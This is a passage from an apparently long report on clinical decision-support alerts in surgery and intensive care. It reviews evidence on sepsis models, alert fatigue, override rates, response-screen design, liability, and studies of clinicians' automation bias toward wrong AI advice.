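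A full 20-bed unit reaches 1,000 patient-days in 50 days, so it would get about three alerts a day at the first setting and five at the second. Either rate seems manageable by itself, but staff also receive alerts from other software, and an alert committee that approves each product separately may never see the total.

Raising the threshold usually makes alerts more reliable. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) tested software that flags unusual treatment decisions, such as a missing drug that similar patients usually receive. They built it from the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients, and 15 critical care experts judged a sample of 222 alerts. The share of useful alerts ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most unusual decisions.

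### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that clinicians respond less to alerts as they receive more of them and as a larger share are false. The drop from 80% to 60% in the example represents this effect. Its real size will vary by unit, and most of the evidence comes from medication alerts, which warn clinicians about an order they are already placing.

*Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared a commercial decision support system with the older one it replaced. The commercial system produced far more alerts, and clinicians overrode a much larger share of them. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, the 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 kidney-related alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among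 prescribers who received fewer.

Both results are consistent with alert fatigue, but neither proves it. The commercial system may have had worse alerts as well as more of them. Prescribers who see the same stable patients repeatedly may have good reason to keep dismissing the same warning.

### Epic's sepsis model and its successor

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly in the outside tests described earlier. Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune using their own patients' data. It was in use at 731 hospitals by August 2025, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

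Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It did better than version 1 at all four. Depending on the site, it had an 82% to 92% chance of giving a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who didn't, compared with 65% to 84% for version 1. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

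| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians' first sepsis-related order, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital therefore can't use another hospital's threshold, even for the same product.

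The third row looks much worse than the second because it counts every score. The model updates every 15 minutes, so a score that stays high for three hours counts 12 times, even if the clinician gets only one alert about that patient.

The figures also exclude some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site. The researchers also did not report separate results for intensive care, and they note that such models may work better in emergency departments.

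A second evaluation shows how much the counting method matters. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran version 2 silently at three Massachusetts hospitals, without tuning it to local patients. They analyzed the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways:

- **By patient.** They took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. There were about 6 false alerts for each true one.
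- **By prediction.** Each hour, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. There were about 24 false alerts for each true one.

The patient-level method overstates the model's accuracy because it ignores false alerts raised earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, so the software had little time to raise false alerts about them. The hourly method is closer to what clinicians experience, but its results depend on the chosen time window. An alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false, even if it would have helped.

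Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting an alert for several hours after it appears. Wong and colleagues recommend this but note that it can't make the alerts more accurate. In the Massachusetts data, muting for eight hours left the model barely better than chance at separating higher-risk from lower-risk patients. This is probably because alerts were most common in the first two hours of a stay, while 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours. An early false alert could therefore mute later alerts while the patient was becoming septic.

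*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models, including those for conditions other than sepsis, performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in the company's own reports. Most of the evidence concerns the models' first versions.

### What an override rate can't show

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. An auditor can't tell from the override rate alone whether the alerts are bad or the clinicians are careless, though people often treat such figures as proof of one or the other.

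The main evidence from intensive care is a 2018 study by Wong, Amato and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested the Epic model. It covered 2,448 medication alerts that clinicians had overridden in six intensive care units. According to *Inappropriate overriding of EHR alerts linked to 6-fold increase in adverse events* in Becker's Hospital Review, two reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. There were 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

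By these figures, about 450 inappropriate overrides accounted for roughly 74 events, and about 2,000 appropriate ones for roughly 55. Inappropriate overrides therefore made up less than a fifth of the total but were associated with more than half of the harm. An earlier study of over 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care found the same pattern. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) reports that the vast majority of those overrides were appropriate and that adverse events, of which the researchers identified seven, were more likely after inappropriate ones.

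Results from other settings are less reassuring. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. The hospital's figures below come from HealthExec's *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients*, but they contradict that title.

| Alerts | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
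|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, several types (2018) | Not applicable (only overrides studied) | 82% |
| Whole hospital, several types (2017) | 73% | About 60% |
| Outpatients, kidney-related | 78% | 29% |

The last two rows have similar override rates, but the outpatient overrides were wrong much more often. In the hospital-wide study, reviewers judged only 2.2% of kidney-related alert overrides to be appropriate. So when EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports that users of a new record system overrode every kidney-related medication alert, the cause could be useless alerts or clinicians who had stopped reading useful ones.

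Even a perfect clinician would override most alerts when the PPV is low. At the first setting in the worked example, 95 of 135 alerts are false, so the ideal override rate is 70%. At the second setting, it is 81%. If clinicians overrode only 20% of these alerts, an auditor should worry that they were following the software without checking it.

A hospital that counts only a physician's first response to an alert can overestimate how many alerts are accepted. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later placed the same order again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

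Auditors need to review a random sample of both overrides and acceptances. They should see only what the clinician could have known at the time. If they know that the patient later developed sepsis, they will tend to judge an override more harshly.

### The kidney-injury alert trial

A randomized trial gives reason to think that an unnecessary alert can do more than waste a few seconds. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports on 6,030 patients at six hospitals run by one health system in Connecticut and Rhode Island. About a third were in intensive care. All had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, which the software detected using a simple rule about rising creatinine in the blood.

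For half the patients, a message popped up whenever a clinician who could place orders opened the record. It offered a link to tests but gave no advice specific to the patient. After agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis, a clinician didn't see the message about that patient again for 48 hours. For the other half, the software logged the alert without showing it.

Overall, the alert made no clear difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. But the results differed between hospitals:

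| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Four teaching hospitals | Not stated | Not stated | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

The non-teaching hospitals had only 765 patients, with 59 deaths in the alert group and 33 in the usual-care group. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data. That makes a chance finding more likely than the p-value of 0.003 suggests. But the relative risk was still 1.58 after adjustment for differences between patients, and the death rate under usual care matched the rate at those hospitals two years before the trial. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis and caution against blaming non-teaching status itself.

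The researchers looked for a cause of the deaths but didn't find one. Patients in the alert group were somewhat more likely to get an order for intravenous fluid, but this did not explain the deaths. Neither did the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts clinicians had to attend to. The researchers suggest that the message may have distracted staff from more important care, or that clinicians felt compelled to act, perhaps for fear of legal consequences. Larger hospitals may also have had safeguards that caught any resulting mistakes.

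*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts did not clearly change mortality (risk ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). Patients in the alert groups had more dialysis (risk ratio 1.16), although the reviewers rated the certainty of that result as very low. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse when the alert came with recommendations for care, which supports including such recommendations in alerts.

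A study's design also seems to affect whether it finds a benefit from alerts. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten nonrandomized studies of kidney-injury alerts reported better patient outcomes, while the randomized trials were less favorable. A hospital should keep this in mind when a vendor offers a before-and-after study as proof of benefit.

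The Wilson trial began without patients' individual consent, partly because the alert was expected to be harmless. The trial tested a rule that detects an existing problem, so its result may not apply to predictive software. But a hospital can no longer assume an alert is safe just because clinicians are free to ignore it.

### Accept, defer or reject

Most response screens assume that a clinician either agrees or disagrees. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, found that intensive care clinicians often do something in between. They asked 24 clinicians to treat four simulated patients based on real records. In three of the cases, software recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. The clinicians thought aloud while deciding, and the researchers sorted them into four groups:

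| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own |
| Negotiate | 12 | Followed some parts of the advice and changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice completely or rejected it |
| Rely | 2 | Followed at least part of the advice every time |

The negotiators followed the advice on either fluid or vasopressors, but not both, in 14 of 36 decisions. One physician agreed with a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. A screen with only "accept" and "reject" options would have forced that physician to record the decision inaccurately.

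The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases where the software disagreed with common practice, so the numbers in each group may not match those in a real unit. Nobody could say which treatment was correct. The study therefore can't show that negotiating leads to better care, but it does show what a response screen must be able to record.

Three responses are enough if the screen asks about the risk separately from the treatment:

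| Response | Meaning | When the alert may return |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The patient is at risk. The clinician then chooses any treatment, including none for now. | If the risk is still high when the clinician planned to reassess |
| Defer | The clinician needs a test, an examination or time to see whether a first treatment works. | When the result arrives or the time limit expires |
| Reject | The alert is wrong or adds nothing. | If important new information appears |

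Under this scheme, the physician who wanted to try fluid first would accept the risk, order fluid and set a time to reassess. The order record already contains the treatment, so the physician shouldn't have to enter it again.

Deferring needs to be easy because clinicians often want to examine the patient first, and they will be guessing if they have to accept or reject before then. In the simulation, 11 of the 24 said they would examine the patient first, for example by using ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see whether fluid would help.

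### Recording a reason

A reason is useful only if staff can record it in a few seconds and someone later reads it. The list below is a proposed starting point for rejected alerts. Each reason would lead to a different repair:

- **Already treating this.** The alert was correct but late, so the hospital should check its timing and shouldn't count it as false.
- **The data are wrong.** A loose sensor or charting error needs fixing at the source.
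- **Something else explains it.** The readings have another cause, like the pain in the earlier example. If this is common, the model may need more information.
- **The examination doesn't fit.** The clinician saw something at the bedside that the software couldn't.
- **It doesn't fit the goals of care.** A patient receiving only comfort care may not need the alert at all.
- **Other.** Free text should be optional.

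"No time now" belongs under "defer" because it doesn't show whether the alert was right. The screen should also have a button to ask a senior colleague for help. Clinicians who don't know how to treat the patient may well press it, but few will tick a box that says they don't know.

If the patient can't wait, the log should capture the reason after treatment. For a blood pressure alert, the anesthesia record already shows whether the clinician gave a drug and when. The hospital could ask about a small sample of untreated alerts at the end of the operation. Asking about every untreated alert in real time would take seconds the clinician needs, and more than half of the HPI alerts in one of the trials described earlier led to no treatment.

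### When to force a stop

A forced stop blocks the clinician's next step until he or she responds. It makes sense when all of the following are true:

- The clinician is about to do something specific that could cause serious harm.
- The alert is usually right, based on local data.
- Waiting a few seconds is safer than going ahead.
- The clinician can still proceed after giving a reason, and can skip the reason in an emergency.

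Few risk alerts meet these conditions. A sepsis alert with a PPV of 20% would block the record four times in error for every time it was right, and it might hide the laboratory results needed to judge it. A forced stop would be better suited to an order for a drug to which the patient has had a confirmed severe reaction. If clinicians start routinely overriding a forced stop, the hospital should review it at once, because either the stop is wrong or they no longer pay attention to it.

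### When an alert may return

A fixed muting period is easy to program, but the Massachusetts data show its weakness. Suppose an alert appears at 6 a.m. for a patient who has just arrived from surgery, and the physician examines the patient and reasonably rejects it. By 10 a.m. the patient's lactate has doubled and blood pressure is falling, but an eight-hour mute blocks any new alert until 2 p.m.

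The sepsis specification above avoids this by letting the alert resume early if the patient gets markedly worse. That could mean a much higher score, a new sign of organ dysfunction or an abnormal test result, but not a score that has moved from 36 to 38. The unit can also limit how long the alert stays silent, perhaps to one shift, so that a new clinician reassesses the patient. Staff decide locally how large a change should count, and they can test their choice by replaying old records.

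The message should show what is new, for example "lactate has risen from 2 to 4 since you rejected this alert." The physician can then judge the change without repeating the whole review. The software should keep calculating and logging the score while alerts are muted, because otherwise nobody can find out how many useful alerts the muting rule has hidden.

The rule should also apply per patient, because several people may open the same record. In the kidney-injury trial, the alerts for a typical patient reached seven clinicians, and one clinician's response didn't stop the alerts for the other six. If the named recipient rejects an alert and gives a reason, colleagues should see that decision and be able to reopen it, but they shouldn't all have to respond to the alert again.

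### Nurses' authority and legal liability

Even with a reject button, nurses may be unable to override a sepsis alert if hospital protocol requires them to draw blood and call a physician every time. Scientific American describes Epic's sepsis model as a cautionary case in which nurses "saw how an imperfect product could become policy." Epic responds that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model, and that the second version performs better.

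The American union National Nurses United has campaigned for protection for nurses who override AI (OR Manager, 2025). According to *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Wells and Park, 2026), employers often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors. The institute is a critic of the AI industry, and the report's focus groups can't show how common the problem is. But a hospital can easily check whether its own guidance specifies who is responsible.

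Few laws protect a nurse's decision to override, so the hospital's policy has to specify what a nurse may do. For a sepsis alert, it could let the nurse record a disagreement, hold any protocol step that seems unsafe for the patient, and get a prompt decision from a prescriber. The nurse's responsibility for the alert would end when the prescriber takes over, and the log should include the time of that handover. Managers should not rank nurses by override rate, because the same rate can result from good judgment or neglect.

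Physicians have more authority but may worry more about lawsuits. In a malpractice case, a court usually asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same circumstances. Under that test, neither following nor rejecting an alert automatically decides the case. The hospital may also face claims over how it chose, configured or monitored the software, and the manufacturer may face claims over defects. The rules vary by state and country, so the hospital should get legal advice on its policy.

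The log can push physicians toward accepting alerts. If a physician rejects an alert and the patient turns out to have sepsis, the log shows who rejected it and when. If the physician accepts a false alert and gives unnecessary antibiotics, any harm is much harder to trace to that decision. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore lead to overtreatment, one explanation Wilson and colleagues suggest for their trial's results.

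A brief reason helps correct this imbalance by showing that the clinician considered the alert. The log should also preserve what was on the screen and the alert's PPV at the time. Otherwise, a lawyer who knows how the case ended may find it hard to believe that four out of five such alerts were false.

### Training models on overrides

Hospitals could also use overrides to improve the software. Singh and colleagues propose treating each override as expert feedback that the clinician preferred a different action in that patient's situation. Developers already train chatbots in a similar way, by asking people which of two answers is better.

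The difficulty is that clinicians override for many reasons. The proposal distinguishes five:

| Reason for the override | What the developers should change |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something that the software doesn't | Add the missing information |
| The clinician disagrees with the recommendation | Adjust the model's estimate of which action is best |
| There is no time or staff to do it now | Nothing; leave the case out |
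| A local protocol requires something else | Teach the model about the protocol |
| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to do it | Offer the clinician support, and keep the recommendation |

The last reason creates what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In their example, 35 of 50 primary care clinicians reject a recommended heart failure drug because they aren't used to prescribing it. A model that learned directly from their choices would stop recommending the drug, even though it would help the patients. Acceptances can be just as misleading, since a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be evaluating them.

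Their solution is to give more weight to clinicians who have shown skill in the relevant area. In simplified form, the model assumes:

> probability that the clinician prefers action A to recommendation R = σ(β × (value of A − value of R))

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β is larger for more skilled clinicians. If A is better than R by one unit, a clinician with a β of 2 would choose A about 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 would choose it about 62% of the time. A skilled clinician's override therefore changes the model more. The software has to learn the value of each action and the skill of each clinician at the same time, from the same data.

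The idea is still a proposal, and Singh and colleagues say they will report tests of it separately. They designed it for chronic diseases, where the same clinician sees the same patients for months and the results become clear. They describe sepsis alerts in intensive care as a poor source of data for it, because each decision happens once and the record contains little context. In their framework, the value of an action also depends on how the clinic is paid, so a hospital would have to decide whether it wants its risk alerts to learn values that reflect payment.

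In surgery and intensive care, there is a substantial risk that software trained on clinicians' overrides will reproduce their mistakes. Clinicians using TREWS promptly dismissed 29% of the alerts they evaluated on patients who did have sepsis. If developers labeled those alerts false, the next version would be trained not to flag similar patients. Clinicians would then see fewer such alerts and have fewer chances to correct the error. The kidney-related medication overrides would be even worse training data, since reviewers judged most of them inappropriate.

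Yet ignoring clinicians' judgment has drawbacks too. The survey on antibiotic timing suggests that a model trained only on Sepsis-3 will learn to warn later than clinicians would like. A cautious hospital could use overrides to choose cases for expert review, and let the developers train only on the reviewed labels. The hospital should then compare the new version with the old one on patients whose records were not used in training, including patients whose alerts clinicians wrongly dismissed.

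## How often clinicians follow wrong advice

An override log shows which alerts clinicians rejected, but not whether the software changed their minds. To measure that, researchers need to know what the clinicians would have done without it. Estimates of automation bias range from 7% of all decisions to almost three quarters of planted errors, partly because studies count different things. In the experiment most like an intensive care unit, physicians would have let 17% of dangerous drug doses go ahead. Nobody seems to have measured how often surgical or intensive care staff act on false risk alerts when treating real patients.

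### Counting the errors that software causes

A fair test gives clinicians the same cases with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no advice. Researchers then count how often advice leads clinicians to correct a wrong answer, and how often it leads them to change a right answer to a wrong one, which is called a negative consultation. The table shows hypothetical results for 100 cases.

| | Right with advice | Wrong with advice | Total |
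|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Wrong alone | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 80% with the software, but four patients receive a wrong decision that they would not have received without it. These errors would not be visible in a study that reports only average accuracy.

The same four errors can produce very different rates, depending on which cases are counted. Suppose the software was wrong in 15 of the 100 cases, and the clinician alone would have been right in 10 of those. The errors then make up 4% of all cases, 27% of the cases with wrong advice, and 40% of the cases with wrong advice that the clinician alone would have gotten right. An auditor who sees a rate of automation bias should check which group of cases it is based on.

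In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. Following the AI's advice changed 29 of the 560 assisted estimates from wrong to right and 38 (about 7%) from right to wrong.

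By that measure the advice did more harm than good. But estimates also came closer to the truth on average, and the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had no time limit. Small improvements on many images outweighed the large mistakes in the average, although the large mistakes would send a patient's sample to the wrong test.

Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the software. Pathologists often disagree about tumor percentages, and one who saw the same image again without advice might have made the same kind of change. A control group that made both estimates without advice would have shown how often this happens.

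Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 crossover study in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made with AI involved being misled by it. In interviews, the clinicians denied that AI had misled them, so a hospital can't rely on asking its staff whether this happens.

For many treatment decisions there is no agreed right answer, so researchers measure influence instead:

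> weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) ÷ (advice − first decision)

The weight of advice measures how far people move from their initial judgment toward a recommendation. If a physician plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the software recommends 200 and the physician settles on 150, the weight is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved 54%. A high weight is desirable when the advice is good, so it doesn't prove automation bias.

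### Early estimates

Most of the early evidence came from aviation. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011; in print 2012) systematically reviewed the research with a focus on health care. It found that decision support usually improved performance overall, but researchers often failed to recognize the new errors it could introduce. In the studies that counted negative consultations, in which a user changes a correct decision to a wrong one after receiving advice, the rate was 6% to 11%.

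Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to check. Human factors researchers had thought that it arose mainly when people did several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also noted that few studies had tested their results statistically against a control condition.

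*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases they prescribed unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

### Physicians misled by ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians with training in AI would still follow its mistakes. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations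 for three of the six cases.

| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The scores cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the wrong advice lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in each of the other three. Scores fell even though consulting the AI was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted it.

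The trial had no group without AI, so it can't distinguish between two explanations. The planted errors may have led physicians to abandon correct diagnoses, which is automation bias. Or the physicians may have been unable to solve those cases alone and only lacked the help that the other group received. The harm from the wrong advice, compared with no advice, is probably somewhat less than 28 points.

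### Physicians who didn't learn from the results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians who use an AI system repeatedly notice if it is often wrong, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

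The group labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked in each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct answer |
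|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | Same for both |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | Same for both |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians rated the drug almost perfectly for the "less sensitive" patients, but still withheld it from 44% of them. In the second, they thought a useless drug worked in both groups. In the first experiment only, Vinas and colleagues also measured how reliable the physicians considered the AI, and found that this made no clear difference to how they treated patients.

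One reason may be that following the label left physicians with little evidence against it. With the working drug, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated patients for comparison. Risk alerts create the same problem. If an anesthesiologist gives a vasopressor after an alert and the blood pressure stays normal, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was false. Clinicians may therefore become more confident in an alert as they use it without learning much about its accuracy.

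The experiments can't show that AI was the cause, because no group saw the patients without labels or with labels from a human expert. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern, though it didn't attribute the labels to AI. The physicians also had no medical history or examination findings, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions.

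### Dosing decisions in intensive care

Two studies by overlapping teams in London examined how intensive care doctors respond to AI advice on fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. The first, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), measured how much advice influenced the doctors by giving 86 of them 16 written cases each. For each case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation.

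Compared with no advice, the AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour and the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Both shifts were statistically significant. Seeing other doctors' choices produced slightly smaller shifts, which were not significant. Neither years of experience nor attitudes to AI clearly predicted how closely doctors followed the recommendation. The study can't show whether the changes were improvements, because nobody knows the best dose for such patients.

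The second study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), tested whether doctors would reject dangerous advice. It took place in a simulated intensive care unit with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and chose again. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

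The physicians then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out:

| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | 76 | 152 |
| Physician would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Physician would let it proceed | 17% | 71% |

The study's abstract gives the first figure as 92% because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. That is a reasonable estimate of the share of unsafe doses a well-staffed unit would catch, provided a senior colleague is available and gives the right answer. The 92% isn't comparable with the 29% for safe advice, which excludes requests for help.

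Junior physicians stopped unsafe advice about as often as senior ones (79% versus 83%), but asked for a second opinion much more often (70% versus 28%). Once per physician, the nurse followed a script and argued for letting an unsafe recommendation proceed. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded the gaze of nineteen physicians. They looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but didn't look more at the patient, monitor or chart. They may have compared the advice with the dose they had already chosen instead of rechecking the evidence. That works when the recommended dose is extreme, as it was here, but it might not catch one that is only moderately wrong.

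The question about stopping the machine fits closed-loop control, where the dose goes ahead if an undecided physician does nothing. The 17% therefore does not estimate how many unsafe doses physicians would actively order under a strict human-in-the-loop design. Advice still affected what they prescribed, since they changed at least one dose after 46% of all recommendations.

### Junior anesthesiologists and planted errors

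*Bridging the experience gap* (Yang, Zhang and Wang, 2026), an anesthesia study from Guangzhou, had a much more worrying result. It tested 32 junior anesthesiologists on 20 written scenarios. Half, chosen at random, worked alone, and the other half wrote down their own plan before using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. Sixteen senior anesthesiologists answered alone for comparison.

| Average score out of 100 | Juniors alone | Juniors with AI | Seniors alone |
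|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62 | 86 | 92 |
| Safety | 71 | 90 | 94 |

In five of the scenarios, the researchers inserted an error into the AI's answer, such as confusing micrograms with milligrams or ignoring a severely narrowed heart valve. The juniors with AI had 80 chances to catch an error and caught 22. They did best on wrong doses, catching 11 of 32, and worst on a wrong description of how quickly a muscle relaxant acts, catching 2 of 16.

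The average safety score of 90 doesn't show that the plans were safe, because graders must have given substantial credit to many answers based on advice with an undetected error. If they had given no points for safety whenever a junior missed an error, the average could not have exceeded 82.

The study also reports that seniors detected 73 of the 80 errors (91%), but they worked without AI, so it is unclear what they were detecting. They may just have avoided making the same mistakes themselves. The result isn't proof that senior review would catch the software's errors.

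Experience can't fully explain why the physicians in London did so much better than the juniors in Guangzhou, because the London juniors did almost as well as their seniors. The London advice was a pair of numbers that physicians could compare with their own, and the unsafe numbers were extreme. In Guangzhou, the errors were deliberately subtle and appeared in a fluent written answer. The comparison is indirect, but it suggests that clinicians are better at catching advice that clashes with their plan than at catching mistakes in a plausible explanation.

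Neither study tested a risk alert. An HPI score of 90 comes with no recommended dose. A clinician can check the current blood pressure at a glance, but a normal reading doesn't show that the alert's prediction about the next few minutes is wrong.

### When the software stays silent

Errors of omission are harder to study because the researcher has to show that someone would have noticed the problem without the software. The best measurement comes from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 Australian medical students prescribed for nine fictitious patients. Each case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In three cases the students had no decision support, in three the software worked correctly, and in three it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one.

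| | No support | Correct support | Wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the errors, but when the software missed the danger, the students did much worse than they had without the software. The researchers had told them that the alerts were sometimes wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

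However, the wrong support always gave a false warning about another drug, and a student who had dealt with that warning may have stopped looking for problems. The researchers had also told students to use the reference when they had no support, which may have made them more careful in those cases. The rise from 49% to 78% therefore combines the effect of silence with other effects. In addition, the participants were students, and most rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair.

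There is almost no direct evidence on how often clinicians follow wrong advice about sepsis or low blood pressure. The closest check in practice comes from Kaiser Permanente, where mortality didn't rise among patients below the alert threshold. But bedside staff there had less reason to be reassured by the absence of an alert than a nurse who can see a score on the screen. Mortality is also a crude measure, since it might not reflect a delay of an hour or two in starting antibiotics.

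*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. It adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has usually been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift. These conditions are typical of a night in intensive care, but nobody has tested their effect on how clinicians there respond to risk alerts.

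### Does urgency make it worse?

FDA treats urgency as a reason to expect more automation bias. Direct tests give only partial support.

Rosbach and colleagues gave their participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Wrong advice overturned a correct answer in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. The study was too small to rule out a large difference. Even if each estimate were independent, the true rate could be about four percentage points higher under time pressure.

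The countdown did increase the AI's influence. The average weight of advice, on a 0-to-1 version of the measure, rose from 0.49 to 0.55. When participants were misled, they also ended up further from the truth, by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19, although each group had only 19 such estimates. In their later analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that participants' own first estimates still counted for slightly more than the AI's, even under time pressure.

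A test outside medicine had a similar result. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed facial recognition software more, and benefited most from it, when they had the least time. They were not significantly more likely to accept its errors under that pressure, but the software made few mistakes, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

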